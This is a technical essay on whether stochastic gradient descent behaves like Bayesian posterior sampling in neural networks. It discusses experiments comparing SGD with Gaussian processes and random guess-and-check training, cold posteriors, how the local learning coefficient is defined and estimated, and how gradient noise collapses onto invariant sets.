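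Random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels, so they couldn't estimate $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f \mid S)$ by brute force. They used a Gaussian process instead. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small, independent contributions. The outputs on any set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the architecture. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix for the training inputs, $K_{**}$ the one for the test inputs and $K_*$ the one between test and training inputs. With squared-error loss and assumed label noise $\sigma^2$, the posterior outputs on the test inputs are Gaussian with

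$$\text{mean } K_*(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{covariance } K_{**} - K_*(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_*^\top.$$

The signs of a sample from this distribution give a labeling of the test set. Cross-entropy loss has no such formula and required a further approximation. For that loss, posterior probabilities were computed only for functions that the optimizer had already found, so the comparison could not reveal probable functions that the optimizer misses.

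With squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues sampled the SGD and posterior distributions independently and found close agreement. Of the about $10^{30}$ possible labelings of 100 images, the same few tens made up 90 percent of the probability under both procedures. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of SGD's probability and 99.96 percent of the posterior's, and individual probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small dataset of ionosphere measurements, as well as for several variants of SGD. An idealized version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitesimal steps, matched SGD less well than the posterior did,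 and the functions it found covered only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability.

The differences described as second-order are still large by engineering standards. With the optimizer Adam and cross-entropy loss, test error rose from 1.13 percent at a batch size of 32 to 2.20 percent at 128 and 2.67 percent at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14 percent and nearly reproduced the probabilities that the most common functions had at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead improved generalization. Adam's function probabilities resembled those of Adagrad, while RMSprop's resembled those of Adadelta. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or optimizer, so it can't predict these effects.

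### Limits of the comparison

With a test set of 100 images, two functions count as the same if they give the same outputs on those images. Mingard and colleagues could not use a much larger test set, because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed. They also found that errors on different images were nearly independent under both SGD and the Gaussian process, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of per-image probabilities. Most of the images are easy, and if the two procedures agree on how often they misclassify each of a few hard ones, they will also agree on the probabilities of the hundreds of functions that combine those errors. The 913 functions that both procedures found are therefore much weaker evidence than 913 independent agreements would be.

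The Gaussian process also differs from the posterior of the network that SGD trained, because it describes an infinitely wide network whose hidden features do not adapt to the data. It also comes from taking the number of parameters to infinity before the number of examples, whereas the free-energy formula keeps the network fixed as the number of examples grows.

The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels. Test error was 13.4 percent for the optimizer and 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both still covered 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3 percent of the optimizer's. This fits their informal explanation of the correlation, which is that a function occupying far more of parameter space than the others should also be reached from far more starting points, even though volume and the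 number of starting points differ in general. Randomized labels make the volumes less unequal, so the details of the optimizer matter more.

### Sampling without gradients

A more direct test uses neither SGD nor the Gaussian process. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several gradient-free methods. The simplest, guess-and-check, draws all the weights at random, repeatedly, until the network fits the training set. They applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks had to distinguish two classes of images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. They generalized about as well as networks trained by SGD, but only when the networks compared had similar training loss after normalizing for the size of the weights. According to slides from a talk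 on the work, SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guess-and-check solutions have higher loss. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions occupy more of the low-loss region than bad ones.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the reported similarity between SGD and guess-and-check to the scale of SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which perfectly fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess-and-check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent and guess-and-check did not improve. Rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change the predicted class, so the scale doesn't affect guess-and-check. It does affect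 SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which push the loss close to zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradient then nearly vanishes, before SGD has moved the decision boundary away from the training images.

In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These already fit every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them to the level of ordinary SGD runs. Networks as good as SGD's must therefore occupy a small part of the zero-error region, which is strong evidence against the assumption that SGD samples this region nearly uniformly. It is weaker evidence against posteriors in general, because guess-and-check does not distinguish barely correct networks from confidently correct ones, whereas the ordinary likelihood $e^{-nL_n}$ is higher for the confident ones.

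Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks helped SGD but had little effect on guess-and-check's accuracy or its chance of fitting the data on each draw, so they concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. The effect of depth, at least, seems to depend on the setting.

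Guess-and-check is only practical with a few dozen examples, because the chance of fitting the data by luck falls steeply as examples are added. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples and ten classes by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{current}}/g_{\text{proposed}})$, which steers it toward rare combinations until it visits all of them about equally often. Among networks that fit the training set, the test accuracy at which $g$ peaks is then the one a random draw would almost certainly have. The longest run took 645 hours. For the smallest of their three architectures,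 with about 76,000 weights, the test accuracies in percent were:

| Dataset | Training examples | Random draw | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

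Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data grows. SGD's lead shrank for every architecture and dataset between 30 and 300 examples, but grew slightly in three of the six cases between 300 and 600. The advantage also grew in the table's MNIST rows when measured as a ratio of errors. A random draw makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise, beat SGD on MNIST in every case, so noise can't explain the advantage over random draws there.

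On larger datasets the comparison may reverse. *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate volumes on four tasks. Networks from the high-volume regions generally outperformed those that SGD found, especially when the networks were narrow. This supports the view that good solutions are plentiful, but if typical solutions are better than the ones SGD finds, then SGD isn't drawing typical solutions.

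*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) offers a reason why the amount of data matters. A network trained on all of MNIST is also at a minimum of the loss on 1 percent of it, but training on that 1 percent never reaches that minimum. Under the volume hypothesis, this happens because worse minima occupy far more volume in parameter space. Adding data changes the loss surface so that the good minima become large relative to the worse ones.

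*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random draws can generalize. The draws are uniform over the parameters of a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit $n$ noiseless examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can represent the true function accurately enough, then with high probability the large network's error rate is at most of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, so the bound improves on a simple count of weights when $W$ is much larger than $wd$. The proof shows that near-equivalents of the small network fill an enormous volume of the large network's parameter space. This resembles the way a singular model can have a small learning coefficient. The theorem shows that SGD isn't necessary for generalization in this setting, but not that SGD's solutions are typical of the parameters that fit the data.

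### Long Monte Carlo runs and cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo method to sample the posteriors of two realistic finite networks, an image classifier and a text classifier. Predictions averaged over the ordinary posterior were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Sharpening the posterior, by raising it to a power well above one, made the averaged predictions better than SGD's, which is known as the cold posterior effect. The poor result from the ordinary posterior is some evidence against the idea that SGD samples from it, since averaging several good networks normally gives better predictions than using one of them.

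In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that computes gradients on all the data and is much more accurate but needs much more computation. Their posterior averages beat SGD without any sharpening. They had left out data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, and they attributed the cold posterior effect largely to it. But the posterior averages did surprisingly badly on test data that differed from the training data. Ensembles of separately trained SGD networks gave distinctly different predictions from the Monte Carlo averages, though their predictions were about as close to those averages as standard SGLD's were.

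Data augmentation makes it unclear how many independent examples the likelihood should count. Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed label curation as another cause of the cold posterior effect. Benchmark designers tend to keep only images whose labels people agree on, so each label is stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes, and sharpening the posterior compensates. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard Gaussian prior over weights was the cause. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*, found that augmentation, curation and the prior can each produce the effect alone, and doubted that a single cause explains it in practice.

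None of these explanations is about SGD, and the cold posterior effect is only indirectly relevant to the function counts of Mingard and colleagues. The effect concerns the quality of an average over many networks, whereas they compared how often single draws produced each function. Also, conditioning the posterior on zero training error makes the likelihood either zero or one, so sharpening it by raising it to a higher power has no effect.

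### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much prior probability lies around individual trained networks. They moved away from each network in random directions, measured the distance $r$ at which its behavior had changed by a fixed amount, and averaged $r^N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that a network drawn from the initialization distribution has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost identically to the trained one.

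The volume hypothesis is about the relative volumes of different solutions, so that number alone is not evidence against it. The number is also probably too low, because with millions of parameters, a few very long directions dominate the average of $r^N$, and a sample of random directions nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for it, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

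Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with an extra penalty that pushed it to fail on held-out images. Both fit the training data, and the one that generalized worse ended with the smaller estimated volume. This supports a link between volume and generalization, but it doesn't measure how often SGD reaches either network. Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that real training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer the weaker hypothesis that SGD's probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighborhood containing it, though the distribution within that neighborhood can be quite un-Bayesian. The mismatched variances in the previous section's quadratic example would be compatible with this hypothesis.

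One of their measurements seems to conflict with singular learning theory. For small allowed changes in behavior, the estimated volume grew as the change to the power $N/2$, as in a regular model. They suggest that this comes from measuring changes in behavior instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior, which limits the contribution of flat directions. The sampling method could also produce this result. At a typical point on one arm of the cross in the little network, nearly every direction has some curvature, so $r$ grows as the square root of the allowed loss, and the volume estimate based on $r^2$ has an exponent of 1. The true exponent is 1/2, because most of the volume lies in a narrow range of directions along the arm. In a network with millions of parameters, a sample of a hundred or a thousand directions could easily miss a similarly narrow range.

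### Same function, different parameters

Even if SGD found every function with exactly its posterior probability, it could choose among the parameters for each function very differently from the posterior, for example by always returning the ones nearest its starting point. This choice can affect how the network responds to later training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled at equilibrium with networks trained by AdamW, a variant of Adam, on modular arithmetic. Both generalized well. After both had memorized new, noisy data, the equilibrium samples kept about 95 percent test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 percent. The weight matrices of the equilibrium samples also had a higher effective rank, both before and after training on the noisy data.

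Matching function probabilities would also not confirm the free-energy formula for SGD, because testing the formula requires measurements at many sample sizes. Mingard and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples and found that the correlation tightened, but they did not estimate a learning coefficient $\lambda$. The imprecision of their comparison would also make such an estimate difficult. At 10,000 examples, a difference of 1/4 in $\lambda$ changes the ratio of two posterior probabilities by a factor of ten, up to a constant. Discrepancies of nearly that size were common even among the functions on which SGD and the Gaussian process agreed well.

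## What does the learning coefficient measure when nobody does Bayesian inference?

The learning coefficient of a solution does not depend on the method used to find it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC), $\lambda$, by applying the volume law to $V(\varepsilon)$, the volume of low-loss parameters in a small ball around a local minimum $w^*$. The definition does not involve a posterior. Defenders of the theory can therefore accept any mismatch between SGD and the posterior, since the loss surface around a trained network still has a volume exponent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* estimates the exponent for regret, a reinforcement-learning objective that isn't a likelihood.

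### Directions and bits

Where the loss rises quadratically away from a smooth surface of optimal parameters, $2\lambda$ is the number of directions that affect the loss (the surface's codimension). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) computes $\lambda$ for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. A hidden unit with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs has $d+p$ weights. Multiplying its input weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c^2$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so one direction in those weights doesn't affect the loss. At a typical solution, unless the network is very wide, each unit adds $(d+p-1)/2$ to $\lambda$.

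A direction contributes less to the learning coefficient $\lambda$ if the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic along it. A loss of $w^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$, although its second derivative at zero is 0, as it would be for a flat line. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that for analytic losses $2\lambda$ is at least the rank of the Hessian. The proof changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a sum of $r$ squares, where $r$ is the rank, plus a remainder that is never negative. The squares alone would give $\lambda = r/2$. The remainder can only raise the loss, which leaves less low-loss volume, so it cannot lower $\lambda$.

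In one of their examples, they compare three settings of the 26 weights in a two-layer linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. All three settings compute the same function with zero loss, but their learning coefficients $\lambda$ are 7, 10.5 and 7, so $\lambda$ depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute. At the third setting, the rank of the Hessian accounts for 12 of $2\lambda = 14$, and higher-order terms account for the other 2.

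Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as a number of bits. Singling out the low-loss set within the ball takes $-\log_2 s$ bits, where $s$ is the set's share of the ball's volume. When the multiplicity is one, halving a small $\varepsilon$ multiplies $s$ by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits. In a quadratic valley, halving the excess loss means locating the parameter $\sqrt{2}$ times more precisely, which takes half a bit, while in a quartic valley halving the loss takes a quarter of a bit.

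This price depends on how the model uses its parameters. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the truth is $f_1$, the loss is quadratic near $w=1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the truth is $f_2$, the loss grows as $w^{16}$ near $w=0$ and $\lambda = 1/16$. For this model the lookup table is the less complex function. They wrote the example partly in response to Skalse's criticism, and they agree that a bias toward small $\lambda$ would not on its own explain why networks learn simple functions.

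### Rescaling and sharpness

Suppose the little network $abx$ has to learn the function $x$. With suitably scaled inputs the excess loss is $(ab-1)^2$, and the optimal parameters form the curve $ab=1$. Multiplying $a$ by some factor and dividing $b$ by it moves along the curve without changing the function. ReLU networks have the same symmetry between adjacent layers, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used it in 2017 to undermine sharpness as a measure of how well a minimum generalizes. On the curve, the Hessian has eigenvalues $0$ and $2(a^2+b^2)$, while the region with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is a strip of width about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$:

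| $(a, b)$ | Sharpness | Width of the strip | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | $1.41\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 |
| $(10, 0.1)$ | 200 | $0.20\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 |
| $(100, 0.01)$ | 20,000 | $0.02\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 |

Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ doesn't change under any smooth, smoothly invertible change of variables that preserves the loss. Near $w^*$, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the new volume lies between $c_1V(\varepsilon)$ and $c_2V(\varepsilon)$. Constant factors don't affect the exponent $\lambda$. The proof works only in the limit of small $\varepsilon$, because the volume at any fixed $\varepsilon$ does change.

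Sharpness does affect the free energy, but only through a term that does not grow with the data. If $r$ directions have curvatures $h_1, \dots, h_r$ and the rest are flat, a Gaussian integral gives

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \frac{r}{2}\log n + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log h_i + \text{constant}.$$

Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\log 50$, or about 2, at every sample size. This lowers the posterior probability of a small neighborhood by a factor of about seven. By contrast, a difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ changes the probability by a factor of 1,000 at a million examples, and that factor keeps growing with the data.

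That comparison overstates the importance of $\lambda$, because a large network can have thousands of curved directions. If 10,000 of them are each 10 percent sharper at one solution than at another, the free energy differs by 477. With a million examples, $\lambda$ would have to differ by about 34 to have the same effect. Sharpness can therefore matter at least as much as $\lambda$ at the sample sizes people use, even though it is secondary in the limit of unlimited data.

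### How the estimator works

Nobody can measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by sampling from a tempered posterior tethered to the trained parameter,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the tether. They start SGLD at $w^*$, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest. The estimate is

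$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

The formula follows from the volume law, under which the volume of parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The integral of $e^{-tK}$, where $t = n\beta$ and $K$ is the excess loss, then falls as $t^{-\lambda}$ for large $t$. Differentiating the negative logarithm of this integral with respect to $t$ gives the average of $K$ weighted by $e^{-tK}$. This average is approximately $\lambda/t$, so multiplying it by $t$ gives approximately $\lambda$. For a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.07 and $t$ is about 72,000.

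The method thus uses Bayesian tools for measurement. It requires the sampler, but not SGD, to draw from a local posterior. Watanabe proved that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased when a hard boundary confines the sampler to a suitable neighborhood. Lau and colleagues replace the boundary with the tether and conjecture that the same result holds under some condition on $\gamma$, which they leave to future work. Scherlis and Belrose call the tether ad hoc.

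### Tether, step size and temperature

A quadratic loss shows what the tether does. In a direction of curvature $h$ the sampler's variance is $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$, so the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

Each direction much more curved than $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds one half to the estimate of $\lambda$, and much flatter directions add almost nothing. Lau and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at about 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST, using $\gamma = 100$ and a threshold curvature $\gamma/(n\beta)$ of about 0.02. If the loss is roughly quadratic, this estimate means that the equivalent of 2,000 directions curve more than the threshold, but it doesn't show that the other directions are degenerate.

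Lau and colleagues recommend a tether strength $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, because a strong tether outweighs the loss. Settings in later work vary widely. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sets $\gamma$ to 50,000 and $n\beta$ to 300 to measure something other than the LLC on a language model with nine billion parameters, which puts the threshold at 167. With those settings, the LLC estimator would return about 0.01 at $(1,1)$ and 0.27 at $(10, 0.1)$ in the example above, instead of 0.5 at both. The invariance theorem is about $\lambda$ itself, and an estimate of $\lambda$ at fixed settings can still depend on sharpness.

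Lau and colleagues tested the estimator's invariance by rescaling two layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed constant. But they had to adjust the sampler's step in each layer by hand, using the known rescaling factor, because otherwise the steps would have had to be prohibitively small.

If the step size is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates that for the loss $u^2$, where $\lambda = 1/2$, the estimator's expected value is 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that step size.

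Temperature matters most where the multiplicity is above one. For $u^2v^2$, the loss at the crossing in the small network, Cai finds that even a perfect sampler would return 0.43 instead of 0.5 at $t = 10{,}000$ with a fairly loose tether. The error shrinks like $1/\log t$, so by Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would take a $t$ of about $10^{41}$. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tries to correct for this kind of error by fitting a curve to measurements at several temperatures.

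All of this assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, but training often stops elsewhere. Where the loss has gradient $g$ and no curvature, the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a negative estimate means the sampler found a good deal of volume with lower loss than the trained network. Cai measured five MNIST networks during training and got an average of −3,161 after the first epoch. Whether the estimate rose or fell later in training depended on which loss Cai subtracted. Between epochs 40 and 100, it rose from 253 to 373 with the network's own loss, but fell from 117 to 91 with the lowest loss on the sampler's path.

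### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, are the main large models with exactly known coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of them, with 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely tracked the theoretical values across that range. The estimates were about as accurate at minima found by SGD as at exact solutions. However, the theoretical values came from a formula for the smallest coefficient among all optimal parameters. Lau and colleagues measured at randomly chosen optimal parameters, where the true coefficient could be higher.

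Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed that ambiguity by generating solutions whose individual coefficients they could compute. They compared five samplers. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, where errors most affect the theory's predictions. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, many of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks correctly more often, though they overestimated $\lambda$ at typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the variant based on the RMSProp optimizer because it fails visibly when the step is too large, while SGLD can return plausible but wrong values. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that the RMSProp variant performed better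 than plain SGLD in a deep linear network.

Nobody has explained why these samplers work as well as they do. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so for $N > 1$ its gradient grows too fast for the standard convergence proofs. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite theorems under which Langevin samplers diverge on losses of this kind. Success on linear networks also may not carry over to other kinds of degeneracy. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient for any polynomial loss in two parameters. Researchers can use it to test samplers on a wider range of singularities, but only in tiny models.

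For realistic networks, Lau and colleagues compare estimates instead of relying on their absolute values. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings and used the same SGLD sampling settings within each set of runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Sharpness could explain some of this. With their step size and 3,000 sampling steps, a quadratic calculation suggests that the sampler did not have time to reach equilibrium in directions with curvature below about 0.4, so flattening a direction would lower the estimate even if the direction did not become degenerate.

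### A definition without dynamics

A quantity can be well defined and accurately measured, and still have no bearing on training. Muta and Imaizumi offer one reason to care about $\lambda$ without a posterior. They prove that, with high probability, every parameter within a distance $\delta$ of a global minimizer $w_0$ of the true loss has a true loss of at most its training loss plus

$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,LB}{n}} + C\delta^2 + \eta,$$

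where $L$, $B$ and $C$ are constants, $B$ bounds the loss, and $\eta$ is a margin that can be small when $n$ is large. The bound applies to any training method that ends in that neighborhood. It is very loose, though. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, 60,000 examples and $L = B = 1$, the first term is 17.5, for a loss that can't exceed 1. The proof also bounds the error using the Hessian's rank and only then replaces the rank with $2\lambda$. Since the rank is never larger than $2\lambda$, it would give a bound at least as good.

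The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can't by itself determine which solution SGD reaches. For the loss $a^2b^4$, solutions away from the origin have $\lambda = 1/4$ if $b=0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$ if $a=0$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $2a^2-b^2$ constant, so a run that starts at $(a,b) = (0.8, 0.8)$ approaches $(0.57, 0)$, where $\lambda = 1/4$. If we instead run gradient descent on $a$ and $c = 2b$, every solution keeps the same $\lambda$, and a posterior would give the same answers if the prior were converted to the new variables. But gradient descent now keeps $\frac{1}{2}a^2 - b^2$ constant, so from the same starting point it approaches $(a,b) = (0, 0.57)$, where $\lambda = 1/2$.

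Changing coordinates doesn't change $\lambda$, which makes it a better measure of complexity than sharpness, but also means that $\lambda$ alone can't predict SGD, because gradient descent does depend on the coordinates. On the curve $ab=1$, gradient descent is stable at $(1,1)$ for learning rates up to 0.5 and at $(10, 0.1)$ only up to 0.01, although $\lambda$ is the same at both points. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the role of $\lambda$ in determining which solutions a network learns is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. Cullen and colleagues use $\lambda$ only to rank solutions by statistical preference and leave the timing of moves between them to the optimizer's dynamics. A theory that predicts those moves has to include something that depends on the coordinates, such as the starting point, the learning rate or the gradient noise.

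## Does gradient noise draw SGD into degenerate regions or trap it there?

Gradient noise can draw SGD into degenerate regions or trap it there, and much depends on whether any noise remains at the degenerate parameters. Unlike the constant noise of Langevin dynamics, batch noise varies in strength and direction across parameter space and vanishes at some degenerate parameters.

### How batch noise varies near a good fit

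With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the gradient on one example is $(f-y)\nabla f$, the error on that example times the response of the output to the weights. There is no noise wherever one of these factors is zero for every example. If the targets contain random noise of variance $s^2$, the errors persist at the best fit, and the match between gradient noise and curvature described earlier takes the form

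$$C = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top] = s^2 H,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The noise is therefore strongest in sharply curved directions and absent in degenerate ones.

In the network $f(x) = abx$, trained on targets that are pure noise, $\nabla f = (bx, ax)$. At a point $(a,0)$ on one arm of the cross $ab = 0$, the gradient noise moves only $b$, so it pushes SGD across the arm. At the crossing, where the posterior concentrates, $\nabla f$ is zero for every input, so a run of SGD that started exactly there would never move.

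### Collapse onto invariant sets

If two hidden neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, those weights stay zero. Parameters like these form invariant sets, which SGD cannot leave once it is exactly on them. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, count one such set for each hidden neuron and one for each pair of neurons in the same layer, which makes 5,050 for a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, derives such sets from mirror symmetries of the loss and notes that the Fisher information matrix is singular on them, which places them among the degenerate parameters that singular learning theory is about.

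SGD almost never lands exactly on an invariant set, so it matters whether nearby runs move closer. Let $w$ be the distance from the set in one direction, such as the difference between corresponding weights of two nearly identical neurons. Swapping the neurons changes the sign of $w$ but not the loss on any example, so near the set each example's loss depends on $w$ only through $w^2$. Each batch gradient is then proportional to $w$, and one step of SGD gives

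$$w' = w\,(1+\eta g),$$

where $g$ is minus the curvature of that batch's loss. After many steps, $\log|w|$ has changed by a sum of terms $\log|1+\eta g|$. By the law of large numbers, the run approaches the set if the average term is negative and escapes if it is positive. For small steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\log|1+\eta g| \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2].$$

Suppose $\mathbb{E}[g] = 0.1$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 4$. The full loss falls as $w$ grows, so gradient descent without noise would escape at any learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the expression is $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$, and the noise draws SGD in. With $\eta = 0.01$, it is $0.001 - 0.0002 = 0.0008$, and SGD escapes. The two terms balance at $\eta = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g]/\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 0.05$.

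The attraction arises because each step multiplies $w$ by a random factor. A step that increases $w$ by 20 percent followed by one that decreases it by 20 percent leaves $w$ 4 percent smaller. Averaging over many runs hides this effect because a few runs go extremely far. After 1,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the typical run is about 20,000 times closer to the set, but the average distance has grown about 20,000-fold. In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that when there is one direction, the sign of $\mathbb{E}\log|1+\eta g|$ exactly determines the outcome. They call saddle points where the noise vanishes Type-II saddles, and they show that networks with very small initial weights start near one.

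The set that attracts SGD may have a higher loss than its surroundings. Chen, Kunin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $\frac{1}{4}(\theta^2-\mu)^2$, which has minima at $\pm\sqrt{\mu}$ and a local maximum at zero. If the noise has amplitude $\zeta|\theta|$ and $\zeta^2$ exceeds $2\mu$, every run converges to the maximum. Ziyin and colleagues found similar behavior in a network with one hidden neuron, whose loss has a sharp minimum, a flatter minimum and a saddle where both weights are zero. When they raised the learning rate, SGD jumped from either minimum to the saddle. A theory based on the variance of SGD had predicted that it would move from the sharp minimum to the flatter one.

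The calculation for one direction ignores sideways motion. Two neurons with 100 weights each can differ in 100 directions, and random noise in new directions tends to increase the distance between them. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that noise of equal strength in every direction can trap SGD by itself only if there is just one direction. With more directions, trapping also requires weight decay or a loss that slopes toward the degenerate region. Noise that acts nearly independently along separate axes can still collapse each of them. Ziyin and colleagues found that a calculation treating the axes separately predicted the onset of low-rank solutions quite accurately.

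### Redundant neurons in trained networks

Chen, Kunin and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU units with a smooth alternative, because ReLU's extra symmetry could enlarge the invariant sets. In several layers, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and nearly identical outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts.

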